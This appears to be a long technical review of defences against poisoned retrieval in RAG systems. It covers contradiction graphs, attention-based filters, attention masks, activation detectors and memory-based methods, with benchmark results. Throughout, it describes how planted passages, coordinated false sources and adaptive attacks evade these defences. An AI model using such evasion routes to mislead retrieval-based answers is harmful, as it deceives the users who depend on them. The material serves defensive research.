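The main tables in *ReliabilityRAG* cover hidden instructions, but an appendix repeats the tests with false statements. Shen and colleagues replaced one of ten passages with a false one, repeating its text ten times for questions and three times for biographies. They put it either first or last in the ranking, and GPT-4o marked the answers. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with the false passage first and then last:

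| Task | Undefended | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, accuracy | 45%, 55% | 67%, 68% | 70%, 76% |
| NQ, accuracy | 59%, 64% | 58%, 59% | 64%, 66% |
| TriviaQA, accuracy | 43%, 58% | 60%, 62% | 60%, 71% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 75, 73 | 61, 65 | 79, 80 |

ReliabilityRAG did at least as well as RobustRAG in every case, and much better on biographies. Most of that advantage existed even without an attack, when ReliabilityRAG scored 80 and RobustRAG 61. With ReliabilityRAG, the model writes from whole passages instead of a list of keywords.

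Rank mattered most on TriviaQA, where the smallest share of passages, 19%, contained the answer. At that rate, nine honest passages would supply fewer than two correct answers on average, so there would often be one correct answer and one false one. The false passage wins such a tie if it ranks first and loses if it ranks last, which probably explains much of the 11-point difference in accuracy.

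The appendix doesn't give attack success rates for false statements, but *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a DeepSeek model on RealtimeQA. When the false passage ranked first of ten, the attack succeeded 57% of the time without a defence, 13% with RobustRAG and 14% with ReliabilityRAG. When it ranked last, the rates were 35%, 5% and 6%. ReliabilityRAG answered more questions correctly than RobustRAG, by eight percentage points in the first case and five in the second. On this evidence, that accuracy is its advantage, since the two defences stop about the same share of attacks.

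One of Shen and colleagues' checks suggests that contradictions account for only part of the protection. Using Mistral 7B and hidden instructions on RealtimeQA, they reversed each of the NLI model's decisions with a probability of one half, which makes the graph random. Accuracy was 55% with the instruction in the first passage and 51% with it in the last, compared with 68% and 60% for the normal method and 49% and 12% for undefended RAG. Even a random graph makes the system drop some passages, and the tie-break favours those near the top, so a harmful passage in last place is often dropped. Some of the system's success may therefore come from reading fewer low-ranked passages.

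### Weighing contradictions instead of forbidding them

A single line in ReliabilityRAG's graph keeps two passages out of the same group, even if the NLI model drew it by mistake. RADAR, the defence by Chen and colleagues, treats a contradiction as a cost to weigh against other evidence. It sets yᵢ to 1 to keep passage i and to 0 to discard it, and looks for the choices that minimise

$$E(y)=\sum_i \left[y_iF_i+(1-y_i)S_i\right]+\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,|y_i-y_j|$$

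Sᵢ is the penalty for discarding passage i, which is higher if the passage's answer agrees with many others or the passage ranks near the top. Fᵢ is the penalty for keeping it, which is higher if its answer contradicts widely supported ones. Mᵢⱼ is the penalty for keeping only one of passages i and j when their answers agree. An established algorithm called minimum cut finds the exact solution quickly.

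In a test by RADAR's designers, RADAR did only slightly better than ReliabilityRAG with ten passages. It did much better when the false passage ranked first among 50. Its accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 64% and 19% for ReliabilityRAG. RADAR still favours answers that many passages support, so a large group of planted passages could mislead it too.

### Comparing sentences in longer texts

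Two biographies can agree on most points but differ on one date. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that current NLI models, which learn mostly from pairs of sentences, may struggle to compare longer texts. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the graph from single sentences. It checks for both support and contradiction between sentences from different passages, and removes sentences that fit badly with the rest. If too many contradictions remain, or the remaining sentences come from too few websites, the model answers from memory.

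Eletter and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions that need long answers, using 20 passages per question and adding errors to half of the passages. GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score rose from 54% without the defence, MIRAGE, to 83% with it. When every passage contained errors, the model scored 78% with MIRAGE and 76% without retrieval, so the benefit in that case came mainly from ignoring the passages.

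MIRAGE relies on false claims contradicting one another. In the tests, GPT-4o-mini altered the passages one at a time, and nothing required the altered passages to agree. An attacker could plant the same false date on several websites, which would give it the support and variety of sources that MIRAGE looks for.

### Sampling from fifty passages

Each additional passage doubles the number of possible groups. A computer can check the roughly one million groups for 20 passages in milliseconds, but 50 passages have about a million billion. For larger searches, Shen and colleagues therefore draw random samples. In each of 20 rounds, the system draws two passages, and each passage is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. The model answers once from each pair, so the contradiction graph contains 20 answers instead of 50.

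At these settings, the first passage has about a 10% chance of selection in each draw and the 50th about 0.06%. The 50th is selected at least once in the 40 draws for only about 2% of questions. The model so rarely receives a passage that far down the list that a false one does little harm and an accurate one is unlikely to help.

With GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, accuracy was 75% when the false passage was 25th or 50th, compared with 64% and 63% for RobustRAG. When the false passage was first, accuracy was 60%, slightly below RobustRAG's 63%.

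Shen and colleagues also tested sampling with up to 20 of the 50 passages corrupted, and its accuracy fell much more slowly than RobustRAG's. The corrupted passages contained hidden instructions and were always the lowest-ranked. Shen and colleagues had replaced irrelevant passages with rewordings of relevant ones, so every uncorrupted passage contained the right answer.

The weights explain much of the result. The bottom 20 passages share less than 4% of the total weight, so on average 18 or 19 of the 20 pairs would contain no corrupted passage. If the attacker had controlled the top 20 instead, only about 1% of pairs would have been without a corrupted passage. So sampling can withstand many false passages near the bottom, but the test doesn't show that it can withstand 40% corruption in general.

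A similar test with ten passages and no sampling is more informative, because the system reads every passage and uses rank only to break ties. When the last four passages were corrupted, accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% for ReliabilityRAG and 26% for RobustRAG.

The sampling version has its own guarantee that, if false passages hold 10% of the weight, at least half of the 20 pairs will be free of them in about 98% of cases. The first-ranked passage alone has almost exactly that weight. Yet when Shen and colleagues put a hidden instruction in that passage, it reached the final group for 61% of RealtimeQA questions. They point out that many retrieved passages are irrelevant, and once those drop out, the corrupted passage has a much larger share of what remains.

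### When the largest group is wrong

An NLI model may label two consistent answers as contradictory. Suppose three honest passages give Everest's height as 8,849 metres and two give it as 29,032 feet, while three planted passages agree on some other height. If the model treats the two correct figures as contradictory, the honest passages split into groups of three and two. The planted group then ties with the larger honest group, and search rank breaks the tie. Questions with several right answers can split honest passages in the same way.

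The opposite mistake is to miss a contradiction, which lets a corrupted passage join the uncorrupted ones. Shen and colleagues found that the NLI model rarely detects a contradiction between a correct answer, such as "Everest", and one that adds a false alternative, such as "Everest or Fuji". With sampling, and with the corrupted passage placed first, attacks that used such answers got that passage into the final group for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the language model often chose the answer that the other passages supported.

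Any false passage that reaches the final group can also affect how the model reads the others, because the passages are no longer isolated. Shen and colleagues concede that a passage might yield a harmless answer when the model reads it alone but mislead the model later, and their theorem assumes that this doesn't happen.

False passages that agree with one another are a more serious problem. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of the contradiction filter on ten retrieved passages per question, after planting five that supported the same wrong answer. Across five tests, it missed between 79% and 100% of the planted passages and removed between 19% and 53% of the honest ones. These tests were well outside the theorem's limit of one false passage in five. Their version also appears to compare whole passages instead of short answers, so it may do worse than the original. But the result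 is what one would expect from the method, because five agreeing passages form the largest group unless at least five honest ones also agree.

Shen and colleagues suggest following their filter with another defence, such as RobustRAG. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would help much. Its three layers of defence cut the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG texts from 79% to 1%, but an attack adapted to those layers succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence. *TriShieldRAG* concludes that defences which judge passages by their agreement tend to fail together. ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG both favour the answer with the most support, so a large enough group of planted passages could defeat both.

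## Can the defence work on the model's attention?

The defences described so far compare texts, either the retrieved passages or the answers a model gives from them. Other defences work on attention, which is part of the language model's internal calculation.

For each token in a prompt, a language model gives a weight to every token up to that point, and the weights add up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which lets the word "it" take its meaning from a noun in an earlier sentence. The model repeats this in many layers, each with several separate sets of weights called heads. When the model writes an answer, the weights roughly indicate which parts of the prompt it is using. If it is about to write "Fuji", much of the weight may fall on the word "Fuji" in one passage.

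A defence can use the model's attention weights to find and filter out passages with too much influence. It can also isolate passages by restricting these weights so that the model processes each passage without reference to the others.

### Finding the passage that draws the most attention

Choudhary and colleagues reason that if one false passage among ten determines the answer, it must have more influence than the honest ones, and that the weights should show this. Their Attention-Variance Filter, or AV Filter, averages the weights over all layers and heads. This gives a number A[i, j] for the attention that token i of the answer pays to token j of the prompt. The score of a passage z is

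$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{l}\ \sum_{j \in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z)} A[i,j]$$

where l is the number of tokens in the answer and Top_α(z) is the set of α tokens in the passage that receive the most attention. The filter divides each score by the total for all the passages, which turns it into a percentage. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and no limit. Counting only a few tokens stops a long passage from scoring highly just because it has more words.

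The filter then works as follows:

1. It sorts the passages by score and puts them back in the prompt in that order. Models pay slightly more attention to text near the end, and sorting reduces the effect of this on the scores.
2. It calculates the scores again and takes their variance, the average squared distance from the mean.
3. If the variance is 26.2 or less, it stops.
4. Otherwise it removes the passage with the highest score and returns to step 2, unless it has already removed as many passages as the operator assumes are false.

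Suppose the model answers "Mount Fuji" from ten passages. The Fuji passage receives 37% of the attention and the other nine receive 7% each. The mean is 10%, so the variance is (27² + 9 × 3²) / 10 = 81. This is above the threshold, so the filter removes the Fuji passage. If the operator assumes one false passage in ten, the filter then stops, and the model answers from the remaining nine.

Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean variance, measured when Llama 2 processed honest passages retrieved for RealtimeQA questions. They used the same threshold for every other model and dataset, and thresholds from 10 to 40 gave similar results.

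A fixed threshold on the variance is much stricter against one false passage than against several. If the honest passages share the rest of the attention equally, a single false passage can draw about 25% of the total before the filter acts. Four false passages can together draw about 65%, because each one stands out less. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, attacks with four false passages in ten still succeeded about 33% of the time.

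One RealtimeQA question asked how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família had been completed. The correct answer was five, but a planted passage said three, and Llama 2 gave that answer. Tokens such as "3", "of" and "6" in that passage drew more attention than many entire genuine passages. The genuine passage with the highest score said only that work on five of the towers had started.

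### How well the filter works

Choudhary and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o. They used 100 questions from each dataset, and each question had ten passages, one planted and nine from Google Search. With the filter, the average attack success rate was 6.6% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, 6.0% on ordinary RealtimeQA and 4.8% on NQ.

These averages combine results for false statements and hidden instructions. They also match the results of choosing the best α for each model and attack, which an operator couldn't do in advance. The table below covers only false statements, with no limit on the number of tokens. Each cell shows accuracy under attack, then attack success, averaged over the five models.

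| Question set | Undefended | RobustRAG (keywords) | AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 45%, 22% | 53%, 5% | 52%, 8% |
| RealtimeQA | 46%, 23% | 53%, 5% | 57%, 8% |
| NQ | 51%, 8% | 52%, 2% | 53%, 4% |

RobustRAG stopped more of the attacks than the AV Filter on all three datasets. The AV Filter gave more correct answers on ordinary RealtimeQA and about the same number on the other two. On NQ the attack rarely worked even without a defence, so we can learn little about either method from that row.

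The two defences can also work together, with the AV Filter removing passages before RobustRAG processes the rest. In tests with three of the models, attacks on this combination succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, counting both false statements and hidden instructions.

When there was no attack, the filter reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Choudhary and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 24%, which is the share of honest passage sets from which the filter removed anything. Since the filter could remove only one passage in ten, it discarded about 2.4% of the honest passages. The researchers accept these mistakes because losing one honest passage usually matters less than keeping a false one.

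The filter did worse when the passages came from Wikipedia. Average attack success, again including hidden instructions, was about 15% on both NQ and HotpotQA. Without a defence, the attacks were also far more effective, and false statements alone succeeded 44% of the time on NQ and 66% on HotpotQA. The filter could also reduce clean accuracy more. With α = 5, Mistral's accuracy on NQ fell from 59% to 43%.

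Length may explain some of the filter's success. The passages with false statements averaged about 370 to 390 characters, roughly twice as long as the honest ones, and longer passages tend to score higher when there is no limit on tokens. Among attacks that had worked on undefended Llama 2 and Mistral, the filter removed the false passage in 70% to 95% of cases with no limit and in 47% to 97% with α = 5. Detection fell most for Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, from 77% to 47%. But detection with α = 5 was usually well above chance, so length can't be the main explanation.

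### When the true passage draws the attention

A passage can draw a lot of attention because it contains the right answer, so the filter works only if false passages are in the minority and at least two honest passages contain the right answer. Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants the model to give a particular answer, so the filter might not detect attacks with other aims, such as changing the tone of the response.

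If only one of ten passages names Everest and only one names Fuji, the filter is likely to remove whichever one the model followed. This helps if the model answered "Fuji", but if it answered "Everest", the filter removes the only true evidence and leaves the false passage, so the second answer may be worse than the first. This may be why the filter lowered accuracy under attack from 57% to 52% for Llama 2 on NQ, where the false statements had succeeded only 6% of the time without the filter.

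Attackers who knew how the filter worked and optimised passages to evade it succeeded up to 35% of the time. However, they needed hours of computation per question and full access to the model and the retrieved passages.

*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and Zhao, 2026) examines the same effect across the whole set of passages. Its detector, D-SCAN, measures the entropy of the attention, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. In the Fuji example, the entropy is 2.04, compared with 2.30 if all ten passages drew equal attention. The paper reports that entropy falls during an attack, and that D-SCAN can detect some attacks that fail to change the answer.

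Several planted passages that agree may split the model's attention among themselves. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method meant for this case. TRACE uses gradients to measure how much a small change to a token would alter the model's prediction, and looks for influential words that recur across passages. In tests with five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages, it flagged 88% of the attacked sets and 13% of the unattacked ones at a balanced setting.

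At that setting, TRACE considers only words that appear in at least four passages, so it would miss a lone false passage. It can also raise a false alarm when honest passages agree. In 17 sets where at least three honest passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish agreement caused by an attack from agreement between passages that are right.

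### Stopping passages from attending to one another

Dekel and colleagues don't try to identify the false passage. Their method, Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), changes which tokens can attend to which. Normally, tokens in a later passage can attend to all the earlier passages, so the model may interpret the later passage differently because of them. SDAG blocks this with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that applies to every layer and head:

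$$A_{r,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \ge c \text{ and } (c \in B_T \text{ or } r \in B_C) \\ 1 & \text{if } r \ge c \text{ and } r, c \in B_i \text{ for some passage } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A one means that the token at position r may attend to the token at position c. The condition r ≥ c is the usual rule that a token can't attend to later ones. B_T is the block of instructions at the start, B_i is the block for passage i, and B_C contains the question and other material after the passages. The answer follows the same rule as B_C. For a prompt with two passages, the mask has this effect:

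| Part of the prompt | Other parts it normally attends to | Other parts it attends to with SDAG |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | None |
| Everest passage | Instructions | Instructions |
| Fuji passage | Instructions, Everest passage | Instructions |
| Question and answer | Everything before them | Everything before them |

Only one entry changes. With SDAG, the model still writes a single answer from all the passages, so it doesn't need a rule for combining separate answers.

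Dekel and colleagues compared SDAG with ordinary attention and with RAGDefender, the filter that looks for passages resembling one another. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset and put the false passages straight among the retrieved ones. These are the results for Llama 8B on NQ, with accuracy first and then attack success:

| False passages | Undefended | SDAG | RAGDefender | SDAG and RAGDefender |
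|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33%, 41% | 37%, 17% | 28%, 33% | 31%, 17% |
| 1 of 10 | 35%, 36% | 37%, 10% | 35%, 18% | 31%, 6% |
| 2 of 5 | 25%, 52% | 23%, 39% | 35%, 19% | 31%, 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 20%, 55% | 20%, 43% | 38%, 20% | 34%, 14% |

SDAG did best against a single false passage. With two or three, most attacks still succeeded against SDAG alone. Combining SDAG with RAGDefender produced the fewest false answers in these cases, but RAGDefender alone produced more correct answers.

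SDAG also reduced attack success much more than it improved accuracy. With one false passage in five, attack success fell by 24 percentage points while accuracy rose by four. Dekel and colleagues explain that the model sometimes replaces the attacker's answer with another wrong one, either from a legitimate passage or from its training.

The 17% in the first row may be a little low. In two of the paper's other tests, which appear to use the same settings, the attack succeeded 25% and 27% of the time with SDAG. Without SDAG, the attack in the second test succeeded 45% of the time, so the defence still prevented a large share of the attacks.

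SDAG also helps larger models. With Llama 70B and one false passage in five, attack success on NQ fell from 39% to 18%, and accuracy rose from 42% to 44%. With Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, attack success fell from 51% to 36%. That test left out questions on which the model hadn't finished its reasoning within 512 tokens.

### Why the mask helps

Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a false passage corrupt the model's representation of honest ones. To test this, they took the representation of one honest passage at a time and hid the other passages. They then measured the probability that the model would begin the correct answer, which averaged 6.0% with representations from SDAG and 4.9% with those from ordinary attention.

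This is weaker evidence than it seems. In their main tests with one false passage, that passage came last, just before the question. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a false passage in that position can't alter the representations of the honest passages before it. If the false passage was also last when they measured these probabilities, the difference must come from honest passages affecting one another.

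The position of the false passage was also varied, using Llama 8B on NQ with five passages. SDAG cut attack success from 42% to 28% when the false passage came first, where it could affect all the honest ones, and from 45% to 27% when it came last, where it could affect none of them. Protecting the honest passages therefore can't be the whole explanation. The mask also stops a false passage from drawing on honest ones and honest ones from drawing on each other, and either change could matter.

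False passages that resemble the honest ones are more successful against SDAG. With five candidate false passages per question, choosing the one closest to the average of the honest passages gave a 23% success rate on NQ, while choosing the farthest gave 15%. This is a problem for filters that look for outliers, because the most effective false passages stand out least.

### The cost, and what fine-tuning recovers

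Blocking attention between passages could make it harder to combine facts. In one of Dekel and colleagues' examples, one passage names the university where Albert Einstein worked and another gives its location. With SDAG, neither passage can attend to the other, but the question and answer can attend to both, so the model can still combine the two facts.

They tested this on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, giving the model only the honest passages needed for the answer:

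| Model | Ordinary attention | SDAG | SDAG after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen 7B | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 73% | 80% |

The models had originally been trained with ordinary attention, not with the mask. Briefly fine-tuning them (training them further) on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with the mask recovered the loss. However, the comparison favours the fine-tuned models, because the models with ordinary attention had no extra training on HotpotQA. Some of the gain, particularly Llama's rise to 92%, may come from learning the kind of answer used in the dataset. The test also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models resist false passages as well as before.

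### Why there is no certificate

RobustRAG's proofs work because a false passage can corrupt only the answer generated from that passage. SDAG has no such limit. Suppose a planted passage claims that every source naming Everest is out of date. SDAG's mask prevents this claim from changing how the model processes a later passage that names Everest. But the question and the answer attend to both passages, so the model can still combine the two and reject Everest as the answer.

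The passages also compete for attention when the model writes. The attention weights in each head add up to 1, so if the false passage takes 0.9 in one head, only 0.1 remains for everything else. The mask doesn't limit this share. A third approach limits it by scaling attention by an estimate of each passage's credibility, but this requires a reliable way to judge credibility.

The AV Filter has no certificate either. Choudhary and colleagues describe attention as an approximate sign of influence and don't claim that it measures what caused the answer. A passage that receives little attention may still have changed the answer.

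### Reading other internal signals

Besides attention weights, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses activations to detect when a model is about to give a planted answer.

RevPRAG collects the activations for the last token of the prompt from every layer. It needs labelled examples of the model answering correctly after reading accurate passages and of it giving the attacker's answer after reading planted ones. A small neural network learns to place cases of the same kind close together and cases of different kinds far apart. RevPRAG then gives each new case the label of its nearest neighbour among 100 labelled examples.

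Across three datasets and five models, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of the planted answers. It usually flagged 1% to 2% of correct answers by mistake, though this false-positive rate reached 7% for Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA. With only one planted passage among five, it still caught 97% to 99% of the planted answers on HotpotQA, with false-positive rates of 2% to 5%.

These figures may not carry over to ordinary use. The planted passages came from attack methods and the accurate ones from the original collections, so RevPRAG may have learned to recognise planted text as well as deception. Tan, Luan and colleagues added spelling and grammatical mistakes to the accurate passages and the results barely changed, but the mistakes made those passages less like the polished planted text. A harder test would use the same model to write both kinds of passage.

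Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose attacks succeed on one question in 1,000, and RevPRAG catches 98% of these and flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, it would flag 98 planted answers and 999 answers that weren't planted. RevPRAG also doesn't supply a better answer, so the system would have to decline the flagged questions or try again with other passages.

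RAGSentinel, the filter by Quan and colleagues, needs no labelled examples. It measures how each passage changes a separate model's internal state and subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the passages' shared topic. It then keeps the passages whose remaining effects are similar.

With Mistral 7B and one false passage in ten, RAGSentinel cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 40% to 4% on NQ, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. Quan and colleagues suggest that a false claim leaves a trace in the activations that an attacker can't easily remove. But their method detects disagreement with the majority, which a true passage can also show when the majority is wrong. With four or five false passages, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

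RAGSentinel also discards honest text. It passes on at most half of the passages, so with ten passages it discards at least five even when none is false. Quan and colleagues' false-positive rate counts only the passages outside the filter's distance limit, not the others dropped to meet this maximum. With no attack, RAGSentinel lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 78% to 71% on NQ, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. Mistral's accuracy fell by between zero and five percentage points.

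### Who can use these defences

Commercial services generally return a model's text without its attention weights or activations. An operator who runs an open model can read these values, and so can the company that provides a closed model, but other operators need a substitute for them.

For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues had Mistral 7B calculate the attention scores. When the scores included all tokens, this cut the success rate of false statements from 27% to 9% on RealtimeQA and from 25% to 7% on the multiple-choice version. A substitute can work because both models tend to rely on the same conspicuous statement. It would help less if a passage misled GPT-4o but not Mistral, since Mistral might then attend most to an accurate passage. RAGSentinel uses a substitute for every model and needs only the text output of the model that writes the answer.

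SDAG's attention mask has to apply to the model that writes the answer, so Dekel and colleagues could test it only on open models. RevPRAG also reads the answering model's activations, and Tan, Luan and colleagues suggest that the companies providing the models could run it for their customers.

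## What can decide when false passages are as many as true ones?

Suppose a search for the highest mountain returns five passages that name Everest and five that name Fuji, and the system has no other information about mountains or about who wrote the passages. Perhaps Everest is the highest and an attacker planted the Fuji passages, or perhaps the reverse is true. The system receives the same ten passages either way, so a rule based on how much they agree must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

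Choosing at random doesn't help. If the rule answers "Everest" with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so the average is one half for any p. The rule can avoid mistakes altogether only by declining to answer.

Zhou and colleagues saw this limit when they tested RobustRAG's keyword aggregation with Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, retrieving five passages per question. Attacks succeeded 63% of the time with three planted passages, 75% with four and 83% with five.

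Zhou and colleagues call the last of these a 100% poison rate, but the search didn't return every planted passage. In what appears to be the same setting, planted text made up only 48% of the retrieved passages, or about 2.4 of the five. False answers would still outnumber true ones about three to one if only 30% of the other passages contained the right answer. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found roughly that share in Google's results.

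When false passages are as many as true ones, agreement among passages can't determine which to trust. TrustRAG uses clustering to detect signs of a common author, but an attacker can hide these signs by varying the text. Researchers have also tried two kinds of outside information: what the model learned in training, and how credible each passage is.

### What the model remembers

AstuteRAG, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, treats the model's memory as one more source:

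1. Before reading anything, the model writes down what it knows about the question as one or more short passages. It can write none if it has no reliable information. The default maximum is one.
2. The system puts these together with the retrieved passages and marks which came from memory and which from the search. The model sorts them into groups that agree, notes where the groups conflict, and drops irrelevant material. It can repeat this step.
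3. The model drafts an answer from each group, compares how reliable the answers are, and picks one. It considers where the information came from, how often it appears, how thorough it is and whether different kinds of source confirm it.

In the mountain example, a passage about Everest from the model's memory would make the split six to five. More importantly, it would support Everest from a source the attacker can't reach. But no formula sets how much this support counts, so with two passages for Everest and eight for Fuji, the result depends on how the model weighs its memory against the majority.

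A model's memory isn't always more accurate than retrieved text. Wang and colleagues retrieved ten passages from Google Search for each of 1,000 questions, with no attacker involved, and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the passages. The answers conflicted on 19.2% of questions. In these conflicts, the answer from memory was correct 47.4% of the time and the answer from the retrieved text 52.6%.

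InstructRAG, a common baseline, relies on prompting alone. The model has to explain how the passages support its answer before giving it. This may reveal a conflict, but it doesn't produce a separate statement of what the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues argue that such methods can do badly when most of the passages are faulty.

TrustRAG's second stage is similar to AstuteRAG. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples of how it works, the question was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* has. Two planted passages gave the answer as five. Of the three genuine passages, one was about a catchphrase from the series and two were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also called OC. After the clustering stage removed the planted passages, none of the remaining ones answered the question.

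The model then wrote a short text from memory, which said that the series had four seasons. It compared this text with the three remaining passages, discarded the passages as irrelevant, and kept its own text as the consolidated information. In the last step, it compared the consolidated information with its own knowledge to decide which to trust. It judged the information reliable, partly because the two agreed, and answered four. The answer was correct, but the last step couldn't have caught a mistake in the model's memory, because the consolidated information came from that same memory.

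### How much of the result is memory?

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods using Llama 3.1 8B and five planted passages per question. Each cell shows accuracy, then attack success.

| Method | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 70% | 75% | 38% |
| Undefended RAG | 2%, 98% | 3%, 97% | 1%, 99% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 11%, 83% | 25%, 68% | 8%, 89% |
| InstructRAG | 27%, 69% | 44%, 54% | 26%, 73% |
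| AstuteRAG | 61%, 29% | 26%, 73% | 48%, 41% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 83%, 2% | 87%, 5% | 67%, 4% |

AstuteRAG's figures for MS MARCO are the same as InstructRAG's for HotpotQA at every poison rate in the paper, so at least one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake.

An independent test supports the finding that attacks on TrustRAG seldom succeed. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) used an automated judge to count the answers that endorsed the false claim, again with five planted passages per question. Out of 100 NQ questions, the judge found 59 such answers without a defence, 47 with keyword aggregation, 65 with a prompting defence and 2 with TrustRAG. The corresponding counts on HotpotQA were 77, 58, 76 and 9. The judge was unsure about another 9 TrustRAG answers on NQ and 6 on HotpotQA.

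TrustRAG's accuracy is harder to interpret. It is 13 points above the no-retrieval score on NQ, 12 points above on MS MARCO and 29 points above on HotpotQA, so the model's memory, as measured by the no-retrieval test, doesn't explain the whole result. Genuine passages could explain the rest on NQ and MS MARCO, where planted text made up about 48% and 36% of what the search returned. In these tests, a 100% poison rate didn't mean that all the retrieved text was planted.

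Genuine passages can't explain the 29 extra correct answers on HotpotQA, because 98.6% of the retrieved passages were planted, leaving only about seven genuine ones for 100 questions. A variant of the test with Mistral Nemo 12B suggests that the extra answers came from the model's memory. In that variant, every retrieved HotpotQA passage was planted and the clustering stage removed them all. With no passages left, Mistral still answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% in the no-retrieval test. The no-retrieval test therefore seems to underestimate how many questions the model can answer from memory. Writing down the relevant facts first may improve its recall, and longer answers are also more likely to contain the string that counts as correct.

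On NQ, the same variant planted 96% of the retrieved passages. TrustRAG's accuracy with Mistral was 66%, slightly below the 70% Mistral scored without retrieval. When the attacker controls nearly everything the search returns, the defence can at best recover the answer the model would have given without searching.

The model's own knowledge is also not enough without the clustering stage. When Zhou and colleagues removed that stage and left five planted passages per question for Llama to assess, attacks succeeded 39% of the time on NQ, 47% on MS MARCO and 56% on HotpotQA. The model often had the answer in memory but still followed the passages. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports a similar result for GraphRAG, which turns its collection into a graph of entities and relations before answering. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge reduced attack success by at most 5.8 percentage points,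 from starting rates between 81% and 98%.

If the benefit depends largely on the model's memory, it should shrink where the model knows little. Zhou and colleagues tested this indirectly with RAMDocs, a set of questions from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). Llama 3.3 70B answered only 5.8% of them correctly without retrieval. Undefended RAG raised this to 32.6%, AstuteRAG to 31.8% and TrustRAG to 39.6%, so TrustRAG still helped, but only by seven points over undefended RAG. The model's lack of knowledge may not be the only cause of the low scores, since many RAMDocs questions are also hard because they concern names that several people or things share.

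### Facts newer than the model

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, set out what a system should do in four situations:

| The model's memory | Retrieved text | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Use both |
| Correct | False | Trust memory |
| Outdated or missing | Correct | Trust the retrieved text |
| Outdated or missing | False | Decline to answer |

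The system may be unable to distinguish the second row from the third, because in both the retrieved text contradicts the model's memory. If every retrieved passage names a new office-holder, for example, a new person may have taken office or someone may have planted the passages. This is the mountain problem again, now with a conflict between the model's memory and the search results.

Dai and colleagues built 36,266 multiple-choice questions covering all four situations. For the last two rows, they used facts that appeared after February 2023, when their models' training data ended. For example, one question is about which chip is in the iPhone 16, given as the A18 in the true passage and the A17 in the false one.

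BRIDGE first estimates from the question how far to rely on the model's memory and how far on the search. It divides its follow-up queries between the two in that proportion, measures how well the results match, and then chooses to trust memory, trust the retrieved text or decline to answer. It was 5% to 15% more accurate than the baselines. The estimate is useful because it reflects whether this kind of fact is likely to have changed, which neither source contains. But once BRIDGE has decided that memory is out of date, it judges the retrieved text largely by its consistency, and planted passages can be consistent too.

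An attacker can exploit the same uncertainty by presenting a falsehood as recent news. *GraphRAG under Fire* reports that false claims succeed more often when they are dated after the model's training data. A model that defers to recent sources will accept these claims, but if it stopped deferring to them, it would also reject real news.

### Weighting passages by credibility

Source credibility could break a tie even when the model has no stored knowledge of the answer. If the five Everest passages come from geological surveys and the five Fuji passages from anonymous pages, most readers would prefer the Everest passages.

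*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds this preference into the model's attention. Each passage comes with a credibility score, defined as the probability that it contains no misinformation. CrAM finds the attention heads that most affect the answer and reduces the weight they give to passages with low scores. Suppose one of these heads gives 0.4 of its attention to an Everest passage, 0.4 to a Fuji passage and 0.2 to everything else. If the Fuji passage has a credibility of 0.1 and the rest have 1, the Fuji passage's weight falls to 0.04. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the Everest passage 0.63 and the Fuji passage 0.06.

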